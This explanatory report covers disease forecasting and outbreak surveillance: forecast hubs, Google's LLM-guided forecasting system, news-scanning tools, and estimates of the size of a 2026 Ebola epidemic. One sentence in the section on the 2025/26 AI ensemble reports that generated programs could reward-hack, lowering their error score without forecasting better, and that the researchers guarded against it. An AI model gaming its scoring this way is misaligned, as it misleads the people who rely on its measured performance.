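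The data used in these forecasts were also incomplete. In 26 states, the District of Columbia and Puerto Rico, fewer than 80% of hospitals had sent complete reports for the latest week, although reporting is mandatory. The CDC at least knows how many hospitals should report, so it can publish the shortfall next to the forecast.

The European Centre for Disease Prevention and Control launched the RespiCast hub in 2023. *Performance evaluation of RespiCast ensemble forecasts for primary care syndromic indicators* (2026) covers its first two winters, 2023/24 and 2024/25, with forecasts of influenza-like illness and acute respiratory infection one to four weeks ahead in 26 countries. The ensemble beat both a last-value baseline and the individual models on weighted interval score and absolute error in most countries and forecasting rounds.

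RespiCast shows that the advantage of ensembles holds across many health systems, but it forecasts counts of symptoms recorded by family doctors. Several viruses cause the same symptoms, so a forecast of the total can be accurate without revealing that one virus is growing while another declines.

### The AI ensemble of 2025/26

Google entered these hubs in the 2025/26 season with a revised version of ERA, its program-writing system. ERA's lead over the CDC ensemble in 2024/25 is disputed. This time, Google submitted its forecasts before the outcomes were known.

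*Prospective multi-pathogen disease forecasting using autonomous LLM-guided tree search* (Martinson, Brenner and colleagues, 2026) describes the live test, which covered influenza, COVID-19 and respiratory syncytial virus (RSV), a common cause of severe chest infections in infants and older people. ERA combined several programs that used different methods into an ensemble, whereas in 2024/25 it had relied on a single best program.

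The search also needed protection against reward hacking, in which a program lowers its error score without forecasting better. In experiments on past data, Martinson and colleagues found that measuring errors on a logarithmic scale prevented this. An automated judge also checked that programs meant to implement a particular epidemiological theory did so.

Google Research (2026) reports that it began weekly influenza forecasts in November 2025, for every state and up to four weeks ahead, and later joined the COVID-19 and RSV hubs. By late April, its forecasts were at or near the top of the public leader boards for influenza and COVID-19. RSV had no public leader board then, but in Google's own analysis its RSV forecasts did similarly well. Nicholas Reich of the University of Massachusetts Amherst, who runs the leader boards, is a consultant on the project and a co-author of the paper. The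 influenza hub keeps its submissions in a public repository, so other researchers can recompute the scores.

Martinson and colleagues report that the AI ensemble "consistently matched or outperformed" the CDC's hub ensembles over the season. Bracher and Funk write that it topped the leader board for all three diseases. They see no conflict with their criticism of the 2024/25 result, because Google had changed the method substantially and models' relative performance can vary a lot between seasons.

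This is much stronger evidence than the earlier replay. Dozens of expert groups contribute to the CDC ensembles. The influenza ensemble included Google's forecasts, which would have narrowed any gap between the ensemble and Google's system. The RSV result is particularly relevant to countries with short records, because the system had little past data for that disease. But data on RSV admissions in American states still arrive every week in a standard format, so the shortage of past data was the only handicap.

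The result is less informative about turning points. Google's published rankings apply the weighted interval score to the logarithms of the counts, which measures relative error. A forecast that is 50% too high is penalized about equally in a state with 20 admissions and one with 2,000. This also gives the weeks around a peak less weight than a score on the raw counts would, so a model can lead the ranking by being slightly better in many ordinary weeks. The CDC's warning about rapid changes applied to the same influenza season and to an ensemble that included Google's forecasts. The season's ranking therefore does not show whether the AI ensemble anticipated the peak or only made smaller errors there than its rivals.

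Prediction markets also covered the same season. People bet on an outcome in these markets, and the price reflects its perceived probability. Traders can react to news at any hour, so prices might reflect a change in trend before the models' forecasts do. Dudley and Magdaleno (2026), in *Prediction Markets Underperform Simple Baselines For Infectious Disease Forecasting*, compared 16 weekly influenza markets on the site Polymarket with FluSight. The ensemble and most of the individual models beat the markets on all three scores. On two of the scores, the best mixture of market and ensemble gave the market no weight. On the third, an 18% weight on the market improved the score by less than 1%.

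Traders in the prediction markets made elementary errors. The markets covered the season's cumulative hospitalisation rate, which cannot fall, yet traders in the first market gave about an 8% chance to values below the one already reported. Weekly trading was only $15,000 to $25,000. For measles, which has no American forecast hub, a simple ARIMA model using only past counts beat the markets in every month from January to April 2026.

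Dudley and Magdaleno think their method favoured the markets because it included late prices, which reflected newer data. But the method averaged each market's score over the whole time it was open, so it also included early prices, which may have put the markets at a disadvantage. The comparison is also small, covering 16 markets in half a season.

In its August 2025 outlook for the whole season, the CDC expected the combined peak in hospital admissions for COVID-19, influenza and RSV to be within 20% of the previous season's. The peak fell within that range, according to the CDC's *2025-2026 Respiratory Disease Season Outlook Evaluation*, but the individual diseases did not behave as the experts had expected. A correct total is of little help to a hospital that needs to order vaccines or antiviral drugs for one disease.

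### Smaller countries and other diseases

*Multi-pathogen situational assessment and forecasting of respiratory disease in Aotearoa New Zealand* (Plank, Young and colleagues, 2026) describes the country's first winter forecasting programme for three respiratory diseases, which ran from May to October 2025. The team sent officials weekly reports based on two models, one for current trends and one for forecasts up to 28 days ahead.

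Plank and colleagues had much sparser data than the American hubs. COVID-19 counts covered the whole country, but most testing took place in hospitals, and the epidemic peaked at about 28 recorded cases a day. For influenza and RSV, they had only admissions to four Auckland-area hospitals, which serve about 23% of the population, and continuous records began in January 2025. These series were too short for the trend model to estimate how smooth the curves should be, so the researchers took that information from the COVID-19 data.

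The forecasting model lets the reproduction number, R, vary over time. It multiplies R by recent infections to get new ones, then shifts those forward to the date when a case or hospital admission would appear. Without new evidence, the model's R eventually drifts back towards 1, so the forecast includes a slowdown, but the model doesn't fix its date. That date can be hard to guess, since influenza admissions that season peaked in late June and again in mid-September.

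Plank and colleagues could not estimate the share of infections that health services detected, so they set it to 100%. An "infection" in their model is therefore one that will eventually appear as a reported case. They argue that this does little harm over 28 days as long as testing stays consistent, which was a reasonable assumption for that winter. After comparing the live results with an analysis of the complete season, they judged that the forecasts had performed reasonably well. During the season, late additions and reclassified admissions changed the counts by amounts nobody knew in advance.

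Hubs have concentrated on respiratory diseases, but the CDC has also run forecasting challenges for dengue in 2015 and for West Nile virus in 2020, 2022 and 2023. The main findings from COVID-19 seem to hold for dengue too. Cramer and colleagues cite earlier work in which ensembles beat single models on dengue and Ebola, and Lopez and colleagues cite dengue forecasts that were overconfident in the same way as the COVID-19 forecasts. Epidemic timing is harder to forecast for dengue than for winter influenza, because large dengue outbreaks do not come every year.

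### What a good score leaves out

Nearly every hub scores forecasts against a reported number, so a team does best by predicting changes in reporting as well as in infections. Suppose 10,000 people are infected this week and clinics report 30% of them, or 3,000 cases. Four weeks later there are 12,000 infections, but more people test at home and clinics report only 20%, or 2,400. A forecast of 2,400 would be perfect, while a team that correctly predicted the rise in infections but assumed unchanged reporting would have forecast 3,600 and scored badly.

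In the United States, such shifts are usually gradual, and other data can reveal them. Where reporting is weaker, forecast scores can be misleading. If clinics in an outbreak area stop sending forms and never catch up, the official count falls and stays low. A forecast of decline then scores well, and a model that correctly predicted the outbreak appears to have raised a false alarm. A hub in such a country would need another measure of what happened in at least some places, such as records from a few reliable hospitals. New Zealand's hospital data for influenza are an example, although they cover only severe illness in one region.

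The evidence is also thin for new diseases. The US hub's evaluation of COVID-19 death forecasts begins in late April 2020, when the first American wave was already declining and the hub was receiving forecasts from only four models. Case forecasts began that July. The hub therefore has no scores from the weeks when the virus first spread through the country, when officials had to make the most decisions with the least data. By 2021 it was receiving death forecasts from about 41 models a week, and modelers had a year of counts to work with.

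## Systems that search for outbreak signals in news and clinic reports

Forecasting models need a series of counts, which doesn't yet exist for a disease that has just begun to spread. The first sign may be a short item on a local radio station's website or an unusual number of feverish patients at one clinic. Health agencies, universities and companies run software that searches for such signs, and language models now do some of the reading.

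### From a news story to an alert

Suppose a radio station near a border posts a story in French about a "strange fever" that has killed five people in a village. The story passes through about seven steps before it reaches an official who can act on it:

1. The program collects new text from news sites, government bulletins, mailing lists and social media. If nobody has published anything about the deaths, the search ends here.
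2. It translates the text, or searches the original for keywords in that language.
3. It classifies the text as relevant or irrelevant, which means throwing out stories about "election fever" and viral videos.
4. It extracts the disease, the date, the number of cases and the place. Four countries have "Guinea" in their names, so a careless program can put an outbreak on the wrong continent.
5. It groups duplicates. If 40 newspapers copy one agency report, the analyst should see one event. A program that merges too freely can hide a second outbreak in the next district.
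6. It ranks the events by how dangerous they look.
7. A human analyst checks the highest-ranked events and decides which to pass on.

HealthMap, a service from Boston Children's Hospital, worked for most of its two decades by scanning hundreds of thousands of sites for keywords in various languages. Separate classification systems then identified the disease, the place and the number of cases. In *Harnessing the power of artificial intelligence for disease-surveillance purposes*, Tornimbene, Leiva Rioja and colleagues (2025) expect language models to do all of this in one pass. Wu et al. (2026) built EpiGator, which still uses a keyword filter but gives most of the later steps to language models. One model picks out articles about current outbreaks, and others extract the details and summarise each group of related articles. Wu et al. compare the output with reports by medical specialists,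 which can show whether the summaries are accurate but not whether the system finds outbreaks the specialists missed.

A person still does the last step. *Design and implementation of an evaluation framework* (Martín-Sánchez, Esquevin and colleagues, 2026) describes how one officer at the Robert Koch Institute in Germany reads the new articles every weekday morning. The officer keeps an event if it could seriously affect public health, is unusual, could spread across borders, could lead to travel or trade restrictions, or is attracting heavy media interest in Germany. The officer then checks it against official sources and takes it to a daily meeting to decide whether to report it to the health ministry.

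Other systems use clinic records instead of news. They sort visits by reason into groups such as "fever with cought" and raise an alarm when a group is well above its usual level. An American example is ESSENCE, the Electronic Surveillance System for the Early Notification of Community-Based Epidemics. The review *Effectiveness of early warning systems in the detection of infectious diseases outbreaks* reports that a 2009 study tested ESSENCE on influenza-like illness and found a sensitivity (the share of real events it caught) of 71.4% and a positive predictive value of 31.8%. At those rates, for every ten real events, a system catches about seven and raises about 15 false alarms. The alarms also came one to three days late, and the review rates ESSENCE as useful for following influenza seasons but not for early warning.

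Similar methods work on social media. The Brussels Times' *New EU disease-tracking tool scans social media to identify outbreaks* describes episomer, a free tool from the European Centre for Disease Prevention and Control (ECDC) that flags unusual rises in posts about a disease by time and place.

### Why most alarms are false

In the earlier example of an outbreak alarm, five of every 1,000 weekly district reports coincided with an outbreak, and 20% of the alarms were real. Suppose outbreaks are rarer, at one per 1,000 reports, and a ministry monitors 500 districts every week. That makes 26,000 district-weeks and 26 outbreaks a year. With 90% sensitivity, the system catches about 23 of the outbreaks. With 98% specificity, it raises a false alarm in 2% of the 25,974 district-weeks without an outbreak, or about 520 times. Only 4% of the year's 543 alarms are real. Officers would investigate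 about ten false alarms a week and find a real outbreak about once every two weeks.

The next table shows what happens to the same ministry if one thing changes at a time.

| Change | True alarms a year | False alarms a year | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23 | 520 | 4% |
| Sensitivity rises to 100% | 26 | 520 | 5% |
| Specificity rises to 99.8% | 23 | 52 | 31% |
| A phone call dismisses 95% of false alarms and, by mistake, 5% of true ones | 22 | 26 | 46% |
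| A second, equally accurate system with independent errors must agree | 21 | 10 | 67% |

Making a system more sensitive barely reduces the share of alarms that are false, because nearly all alarms come from weeks without an outbreak. Phoning the district to check an alarm reduces that share a great deal and costs little, as long as somebody there knows the answer. Each check also wrongly dismisses a few real outbreaks, so a ministry that worries more about missing Ebola than about wasted trips may prefer to investigate without checking first.

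The last row depends on the two systems making different mistakes, but the well-known ones share sources. *Elements of Viral Outbreak Preparedness* reports that HealthMap and ProMED, a long-running mailing list on emerging diseases, have both supplied data to WHO's Epidemic Intelligence from Open Sources (EIOS) system. EIOS also takes in data from Canada's Global Public Health Intelligence Network. If all of these systems flag the same outbreak, they may be relying on the same newspaper story, in which case their agreement adds little evidence.

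### Evaluations of WHO's system

WHO and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre developed EIOS, a website that gathers news, official pages and social media posts and sorts them by source, disease, place and language. Each agency sets up its own saved filters, called "boards". Martín-Sánchez and colleagues tested two boards at the Robert Koch Institute over two working weeks in July 2023. The officer on duty read the institute's usual board of 56 sources while an evaluator read a much wider one. The institute reported 20 signals from all its sources in those two weeks.

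| | Board with 56 sources | Board with over 1,000 sources |
|---|---|---|
| Articles to screen | 1,138 | 35,546 |
| Signals captured, out of 20 | 15 | 16 |
| Articles screened per signal | 76 | 2,222 |

The wider board captured one more signal and was typically half a day earlier, but it had about 31 times as many articles. The four signals that neither board had on the day all came from restricted official channels, such as the European Union's alert system for governments, so media scanning could not have replaced those channels.

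The sensitivity of 75% to 80% is probably too high. The 20 signals are the ones the institute reported, so an outbreak that nobody there noticed does not count as a miss. Martín-Sánchez and colleagues accept that another denominator would probably have given a lower figure. They also credited a board with a signal if any article on it mentioned the event, whether or not the officer had spotted it. With only 20 signals, the estimates are also imprecise, and the 95% interval for the smaller board runs from 53% to 88%.

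The evaluators found that only 35 of the 56 sources were still supplying articles in December 2023. EIOS marked five of the others as inactive but gave users no warning that the remaining 16 had supplied nothing for months. On the officer's screen, a broken link looks the same as a newspaper with no disease news, just as a clinic that does not report looks the same in a ministry's database as one with no patients.

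Six officers also rated whether EIOS signals led to public health action. Two agreed, two disagreed and two were neutral, partly because they understood "action" differently. Of 223 signals the team reported between February and August 2023, 27 reached the agenda of the weekly conference call with Germany's state health authorities.

*Event-based surveillance in Republic of Korea* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) covers a longer period, following the national disease agency's use of EIOS from June to October 2023. The dashboard collected 99,945 items, about 650 a day. Eight trained staff picked out 2,844 signals and, after checking them, kept 425 events that might threaten the country, or one for every 235 items. The 425 events include repeated updates on outbreaks already under way. Dengue made up 26% of them, and regular bulletins from Taiwan probably account for much of that.

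The Korean agency recorded eight events an average of 20 days before WHO posted them on its own sites. The lead ranged from five days for avian influenza in China to 41 days for dengue in Chad. The agency's staff learned of seven other events only from WHO, which also posted five that they did not consider a threat to Korea.

The 20 days are counted to WHO's posting date, which can be weeks after its staff first heard of the outbreak because WHO posts an event after it has dealt with the country concerned. WHO analysts also use EIOS and could have read the same articles on the same day. The comparison shows that a national agency gains time by reading the news itself instead of waiting for WHO's announcement, but it does not show that the agency knew before WHO did.

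The claimed gain is much larger in Africa. Etien Luc Koua, who manages emergency intelligence, surveillance and laboratories for WHO's African office, says in ICT&health's *How data and AI help detect and fight Ebola outbreaks* (2026) that epidemic intelligence has cut the time needed to detect an outbreak from seven days to two. EIOS now operates in 44 of the region's 47 countries and covers local radio in some of them. The figure comes from an organisation that helps run the system, and its meaning depends on when the count starts. Two days is plausible if counted from the first published rumour but not from the first infection, at least for the 2026 Ebola epidemic, which had been spreading for at least a month and a half by the time scientists compared the first virus genomes in May. Countries in the region also use a shared platform for weekly clinic reports and a telephone-based system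 for alerts from communities, so media scanning can't account for the whole improvement.

### Lead times that rest on famous cases

Most of the other systems are each known for one success. BlueDot, a Canadian company, combines news in 65 languages with airline data and sells the results. It warned of COVID-19 nine days before WHO, according to *From fragmented to integrated surveillance in LMICs*, a review of surveillance in poorer countries. Another review, *Artificial intelligence for coordinating vaccine design, antiviral discovery, and real-world monitoring*, puts the lead at a week.

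Figures for BlueDot's lead over WHO probably differ because they count from different WHO announcements. BlueDot told its clients about the pneumonia cases in Wuhan on 31 December 2019. WHO published its first bulletin on them on 5 January 2020, five days later, and announced on 9 January, nine days later, that a new coronavirus might be the cause. But Wuhan's health commission had made the cases public on 31 December, and WHO's staff picked up that notice and a ProMED post about it the same day, so BlueDot had roughly no lead over WHO in detecting the outbreak.

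HealthMap's best-known success was finding one of the earliest signals of the 2009 influenza pandemic in Mexican news. EPIWATCH, developed at the University of New South Wales in Sydney, searches public sources in a similar way. *Emerging technologies transforming the future of global biosecurity* credits it with finding signals before health authorities issue alerts. In both cases, the evidence comes from taking an outbreak that turned out to matter and looking back for the first mention of it. Such a search almost always finds something, and it leaves out similar stories from the same month that were not followed by a major outbreak.

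Since 2022, the media-scanning cell at India's National Centre for Disease Control in Delhi has used Health Sentinel, a program by the non-profit organisation Wadhwani AI. Its developers reported in 2025 that it had processed over 300 million news articles and extracted over 95,000 separate health events, of which the centre's experts shortlisted over 3,500, or about one in 27, as possible outbreaks. These figures measure how much reading the program saves, but not how many shortlisted events proved to be outbreaks or how many outbreaks never made the news.

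*Effectiveness of dynamic epidemic intelligence networks for early detection and intervention*, a meta-analysis, found that these systems detected 91% of outbreaks on average (95% interval 73% to 97%). The rate was about 85% for respiratory diseases and about 30% for Ebola. An estimated 95% of the variation between studies came from real differences rather than chance, so the average is a poor guide to how well any one system works. Studies can also include only outbreaks that somebody eventually found, so these rates don't account for outbreaks that nobody found.

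The systems also work less well in the countries that need them most. In *Global Variations in Event-Based Surveillance for Disease Outbreak Detection*, Ganser, Thiébaut and Buckeridge (2022) compared online reports about influenza with actual epidemics in 24 countries and found that performance was best in the high-income ones. Kim and colleagues suspect the same problem in their own data, which had few or no events from parts of Africa and East Asia. They suggest weak laboratories and gaps in EIOS's language coverage as reasons. A country with few working clinics often has few local news sites too, so news and clinic reports can both be lacking in the same districts.

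### What language models add

In August 2026 the European Commission reported on a test of AI for combining scattered reports into one account of an outbreak. According to the Joint Research Centre's *AI can improve disease surveillance in Europe, but human oversight remains essential* (2026), AI can help do this faster than manual review. The centre calls the research exploratory and considers human oversight essential before anyone uses such tools in real surveillance.

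Its researchers had described their methods a month earlier in the Joint Research Centre's *The Digital Health Perspectives*. Several language models read the same outbreak report, and the program combines their answers. If two models extract 35 cases and a third extracts 53, a majority vote keeps 35. Like averaging in a forecast ensemble, voting cannot correct an error that all the models share. *An Epidemiological Knowledge Graph* (2025) describes how the researchers used this method to turn WHO's outbreak bulletins into a knowledge graph, a database that links each disease to places, dates and numbers. The remaining problems they list include hallucination, in which a model makes up facts, and models' slowness to take in new knowledge. The second problem matters because these systems also look for new diseases.

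At the Robert Koch Institute, a signal took a median of two days, or one day excluding weekends, to get from its first appearance on a board to the daily report. Instant reading could save part of that time, but it would not shorten the days or weeks before a journalist hears of the deaths.

Language models might help more by making wide searches practical. Nobody at the institute could read 3,500 articles a day, but a model could sort them, and the institute would then gain the extra signal and the half-day with little added work. The model would have to be accurate, because if it wrongly kept 1% of the articles, the officer would still have about 35 irrelevant ones to read every morning.

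Cheaper models also make it easier to scan for diseases that news outlets cover but health ministries don't. Paudyal, Deschinkel and colleagues ran a mid-sized open model on their own computers to classify more than 85,000 articles about animal disease from 28 European countries. Official tracking of such outbreaks typically lags their true start by about two weeks, so scanning the news could reveal them earlier. The ECDC will introduce Epi+, a multilingual platform for event-based surveillance, in nine pilot countries in 2027, according to its *Preparations continue for rollout of new public health surveillance platform* (2026). If those countries record every alarm from the first day, including the false ones, they could produce the false-alarm rates that the older systems lack.

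### Four unresolved signals before the 2026 Ebola epidemic

The Biothreats Emergence, Analysis, and Communications Network (BEACON) combines the steps above with a team of analysts in several countries. It collects news and direct submissions from health experts. According to Boston University, which runs BEACON, AI sifts this material, proposes a threat level and drafts a summary, and the analysts choose what to investigate and publish. The university counts 2,169 published reports on outbreaks in 169 countries. It has also trained its own language model on 5.8 billion tokens (fragments of words) of public health text, but neither figure measures how accurate the system is.

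In mid-May 2026, a laboratory in the Democratic Republic of the Congo confirmed an outbreak of Bundibugyo virus, one of the viruses that cause Ebola disease. WHO declared an international emergency on 17 May. BEACON's staff then searched their March and April reports for illnesses in the region that resembled viral haemorrhagic fever, the group of severe infections that includes Ebola. *Regional signals preceding the 2026 Bundibugyo virus disease outbreak* (Bhadelia, Gikandi and Lassmann, 2026) describes four such illnesses.

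| BEACON's report | Place | Illness | Test results |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March | Beni, North Kivu province, Congo | One suspected case of Ebola | Never made public |
| 10 March | Bokila, Kasaï province, Congo | One death after severe headache and vomiting of blood; several neighbours reportedly ill | Negative for Ebola, according to unofficial reports |
| 30 March | Two villages in Mpanda, Burundi, near the Congolese border | 35 people ill, five of whom died | Negative for Ebola and Marburg viruses and for more than 200 pathogens; genetic sequencing pending |
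| 22 April | Kapoeta East, South Sudan | Three suspected cases | Negative for Ebola, Marburg, yellow fever and Rift Valley fever |

Health authorities knew about these illnesses. Congo's health ministry acknowledged the Beni case on the evening of BEACON's report, and WHO's office announced the cases in South Sudan. Burundi's health ministry led an investigation with help from WHO and two other agencies. In Kasaï, where an Ebola outbreak had ended about three months before, the local clinic asked for basic protective equipment. Investigators went out, but the first test results were negative or unpublished, and no diagnosis became public for any of the four illnesses.

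A negative test excludes only the viruses that it can detect. On 5 May, health workers collected samples from the outbreak that later proved to be Bundibugyo. The provincial laboratory in Bunia found them negative because its standard Ebola test does not detect that virus. When samples reached the national research institute, eight of the first 13 tested positive. The real epidemic therefore began with the same record as three of BEACON's signals: a suspicious illness, an investigation and a negative Ebola test. An analyst who dismissed every signal after a negative test would also have dismissed the real epidemic.

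Nobody knows whether any of the four belonged to the epidemic. People travel regularly between Ituri, the province where the outbreak was discovered, and North Kivu, Burundi and South Sudan, and the virus was probably already spreading in Ituri in April. But Kasaï is far away, and the Burundian cluster stopped at 35 people, with negative tests for a long list of pathogens. Bhadelia and colleagues do not claim a connection, and point out that common local diseases usually explain such cases and that clusters in the region often go undiagnosed.

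That last observation weakens the case that the signals were a warning. The team looked back already knowing about the epidemic, and it doesn't report how many similar clusters appeared in the same months of other years. If the region normally produces two a month, four in March and April would be normal. None of the four came from Ituri. If they were unrelated to the epidemic, BEACON picked up four other problems and missed the one that became an international emergency. The four clusters still mattered, since at least six people died in them.

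Detection worked, but no laboratory kept testing after the first negative result, and nobody had the duty to publish an answer. Bhadelia and colleagues call for a retrospective investigation. Some of the evidence may still exist because Burundi sent its samples to the Congolese institute for metagenomic sequencing, which reads all the genetic material in a sample and can reveal a virus that nobody thought to test for. A laboratory could do this for four clusters in two months, but hardly for the ten false alarms a week in the 500-district example. A system that raises fewer false alarms therefore also leaves more laboratory time for the remaining signals.

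## Modelling the 2026 Ebola epidemic in the Democratic Republic of the Congo

The virus that the laboratory in Bunia missed in early May 2026 has caused the second-largest Ebola epidemic on record. By 2 December the Democratic Republic of the Congo had confirmed 12,550 cases and 6,209 deaths, according to WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026). Modellers began estimating the true size of the epidemic within days of the government's declaration, and several teams have projected its course. The epidemic is hard to model because health workers have missed many cases, and nobody knows how many.

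### From undetected spread to 12,550 cases

The virus probably passed from an animal to a person between late January and late February, according to a model by the US CDC. The earliest documented illness began on 24 April, as Akem and Oben (2026) report in *Operational epidemiology of the early phase of the 2026 Bundibugyo virus disease*. The patient, a volunteer health worker in Bunia, died soon afterwards, according to *The 2026 Bundibugyo virus disease outbreak*. On 5 May WHO heard of unexplained deaths in the mining area of Mongbwalu, where four health workers had died within four days.

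The early symptoms of Ebola are fever, tiredness and headache, which are easy to mistake for malaria, and the test in Bunia could detect only the Zaire species of the virus. The national research institute in Kinshasa identified Bundibugyo virus on 14 May, and the government declared an outbreak the next day, after the virus had been spreading for perhaps three months.

Confirmed cases rose from 8 on 14 May to 2,073 on 14 July (Mwenebitu, Areda and colleagues, *Rapid Geographic Expansion, Decelerating Growth, and Six-Month Scenario Projections of Bundibugyo Virus*, 2026), 5,514 by 22 August (ESCMID, *Day-100 update Bundibugyo virus disease outbreak*, 2026) and 11,613 by 17 November (WHO). The total was still rising by about 440 a week at the start of December.

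Modellers had little experience with the Bundibugyo virus. Its two earlier outbreaks, in 2007 and 2012, had 131 and 62 cases, and each had fewer than 50 in its first 100 days, according to *The First 100 Days of Five Ebola Outbreaks*. The 2026 epidemic reached about 5,000 cases in its first 100 days.

Health workers miss cases partly because Bundibugyo virus often causes milder symptoms than Zaire virus, without bleeding, Yap Boum of the Africa Centres for Disease Control and Prevention (Africa CDC), the African Union's health agency, said in August, according to Health Policy Watch's *Ebola outbreak may be three times the official size*. Only about 16% of contacts had been traced at the time. Fewer than 10% of detected cases were among known contacts, so most patients had caught the virus through a chain of infection that health workers were not following.

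Deaths are also hard to count. In the three weeks to 17 November, 452 of 720 reported deaths happened outside treatment centres. Gravediggers in Bunia have buried far more people than appear in the official Ebola records, according to Reuters' *Ebola death toll in Congo far higher than official figures suggest* (2026). Some of those people may have died of other causes.

The published series has gaps too. Congo's public health institute issues a situation report almost every day, and Global.health's *Ebola BVD* (2026), which compiles the cases into a public list, records many faults in them:

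- The institute released no report for 28 and 29 July, 3 October or 2 November.
- In report 59, in July, Ituri province had 1,772 cases, but the figures for its health zones added up to only 1,706.
- Report 69 contained a sharp rise that came mainly from merging provincial databases.
- Reports 84 to 87, in early August, had no figures for individual health zones.

A model fitted to these daily counts would treat the merger in report 69 as a burst of transmission unless someone corrected them by hand.

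### Little use of AI

Most models of this epidemic are transmission or statistical models. ECDC's *Overview of available modelling evidence to inform the scale and potential spread* (2026), which reviews the work available by 17 June, includes only these and models that estimate spread from travel data. Even BlueDot, known for using AI to scan the news, estimated the size of the outbreak with a simple calculation from population movements and exported cases. Its *Estimating true size of the Ebola Bundibugyo virus disease outbreak* (2026) gives 359 cases by 22 May, with a range of 74 to 1,048.

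An exception is *Planetary Prediction Engine* (2026), an autonomous system that selects geographical data and makes predictions from them. Its developers built it for many purposes, including estimating obesity in American neighbourhoods and food insecurity in Nigeria. They also replayed the period from May to July 2026 and had it predict Ebola hotspots in three Congolese provinces one and two weeks ahead.

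The developers used standard epidemiological methods to produce part of the system's input. They nowcast the infections in each affected zone and spread them over the following weeks using the typical time between one infection and the next, trying averages of 12.0, 15.3 and 18.0 days. Because the test was a replay, it has the same weaknesses as other tests on past outbreaks and does not show that the system helped anyone during the epidemic.

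Machine-learning models had little data to learn from. In June, the record of confirmed cases covered one month, and the two earlier outbreaks of the virus were very small. A transmission model can work with so little data because it relies mostly on assumptions, such as how long patients take to die, but its results then depend on those assumptions.

### Estimating the size from cases in Uganda

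On 15 and 16 May, Uganda confirmed Ebola in two people who had travelled from Ituri. Two cases are few, but they offered a way to estimate the size of the epidemic without relying on Congo's count. McCabe, Ebbarnezh and colleagues (2026), in *Estimation of the size of the Ebola outbreak caused by Bundibugyo virus*, used a method that Imperial College London had applied to COVID-19 in Wuhan in January 2020:

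total cases = exported cases ÷ (daily chance of travelling × days from infection to detection)

Border posts had counted an average of 1,871 travellers a day from Ituri to Uganda. Ituri has 4,392,200 people, so about one in 2,348 crossed each day. If ten days pass between infection and detection, an infected person has roughly a one in 235 chance of travelling to Uganda during that time. Two exported cases detected in Uganda therefore imply about 2 × 235 = 470 cases in Ituri. If the interval is 20 days, the estimate falls to 235 because each infected person has more time to travel.

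The estimate of 470 has a wide 95% interval, from 58 to 1,306, because chance has a large effect on a count of only two exported cases. The estimate also depends on how many exported cases Uganda missed. Epistorm, a modelling group led by Northeastern University in the United States, obtained a median of 773 if Uganda had found every exported case and 1,350 if it had found half. Unofficial border crossings would lower the estimate. If more people travelled than the border posts counted, each infected person was more likely to reach Uganda, so two exported cases imply a smaller epidemic.

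### How travel changes the estimate

The formula assumes that infected travellers stay in Uganda until doctors detect the disease. That was reasonable for people who flew from Wuhan to another country, but most people who cross from eastern Congo go home the same day. *Cross-border travel patterns affect magnitude estimates for the Ebola Bundibugyo epidemic* (Kim, Mills and Donnelly, 2026) used a border survey from March 2020, in which 64.7% of trips lasted less than a day, 25.9% lasted between a day and a week, and 9.4% lasted longer.

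Suppose detection comes 15 days after infection. A trader who visits a Ugandan market for half a day is in Uganda at the moment of detection only if she happens to go on that day. Counting short trips as half a day, medium trips as four days and long trips as the full 15, the average trip gives Uganda 2.8 days in which to find a case:

0.647 × 0.5 + 0.259 × 4 + 0.094 × 15 = 2.8

The original formula assumes 15 days for every trip, which is more than five times too long, so it underestimates the size of the epidemic by a factor of more than five. The full calculation by Kim, Mills and Donnelly gives a similar result. With three exported cases from Ituri, the estimate rises from 460 to 2,515.

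A second problem biases the estimate in the opposite direction. All 15 people who brought the virus into Uganda by 21 June went there for medical care. The formula assumes that infected people travel as often as everyone else, but these patients travelled because they were ill, so they aren't comparable to the traders and relatives counted at the border posts. Without these patients, the number of exported cases is zero.

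| Exported cases counted | Length of trips | Estimated cases in Congo | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | All long | 460 | 114 to 1,193 |
| 3 | As in the 2020 survey | 2,515 | 626 to 6,523 |
| 0 | All long | 0 | 0 to 294 |
| 0 | As in the 2020 survey | 0 | 0 to 1,610 |

An estimate of zero is clearly wrong, but the upper limit of 1,610 cases in the last row is useful. If there had been many more, at least one infected person would probably have turned up in Uganda on an ordinary trip. The limit is uncertain because people who live near the border cross far more often than people elsewhere in Ituri, someone with a fever may cancel a trip to the market, and the survey was six years old. A similar survey from April 2019 gives a limit of 1,428.

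### Estimating the size from deaths

The second method starts with deaths, which McCabe and colleagues assumed were more completely counted than cases. If 33% of patients die, 131 deaths imply 131 ÷ 0.33 = 397 cases. But this is too low while an epidemic is growing, because people who die today fell ill about 11 days ago, when there were fewer cases. The formula therefore includes a correction for growth:

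total cases = (deaths ÷ fatality rate) × (1 + r/β)^α

Here *r* is the daily growth rate, and α = 4.42 and β = 0.388 describe how long patients took to die in the 2012 outbreak. If cases double every 14 days, *r* is 0.05 and the correction is 1.71. The 131 deaths reported by 20 May then imply 397 × 1.71 = 678 cases. Nobody knew the growth rate or the fatality rate, so McCabe and colleagues calculated the total for several values of each.

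| Time for cases to double | Fatality rate 26% | Fatality rate 33% | Fatality rate 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 1,386 | 1,092 | 901 |
| 14 days | 860 | 678 | 559 |
| 21 days | 730 | 575 | 474 |

Together, the two methods gave an estimate of 400 to 900 cases by 20 May. Congo had reported 516 suspected cases by then, but laboratories had confirmed only a few of them.

The death count was uncertain because most of the reported deaths were suspected Ebola deaths that no laboratory had checked. A week later the count had risen from 131 to 240, but the main estimate in the journal version of the study fell to 451 cases. McCabe and colleagues now assumed that Ebola had caused only 30% of the deaths and that cases doubled every ten days. If Ebola had caused all the deaths, the same calculation would give about 1,500 cases.

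Across all the assumptions, the two methods gave a range of about 280 to 2,520 cases by 27 May. McCabe and colleagues argue that the methods' broad agreement supports their conclusion that many cases were going undetected. This agreement is weak evidence, because ranges this wide would overlap even if one method were badly wrong. The range also includes the official count of 1,031 suspected and confirmed cases.

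The fatality rate comes from the two earlier outbreaks, and those figures are uncertain. The US CDC's *Model parameters and assumptions for branching process model of Ebola disease outbreak* gives 34% for the 2012 outbreak. *The First 100 Days of Five Ebola Outbreaks*, which includes probable and suspected cases, gives 55%. With 55%, the 131 deaths would imply about 400 cases instead of 678.

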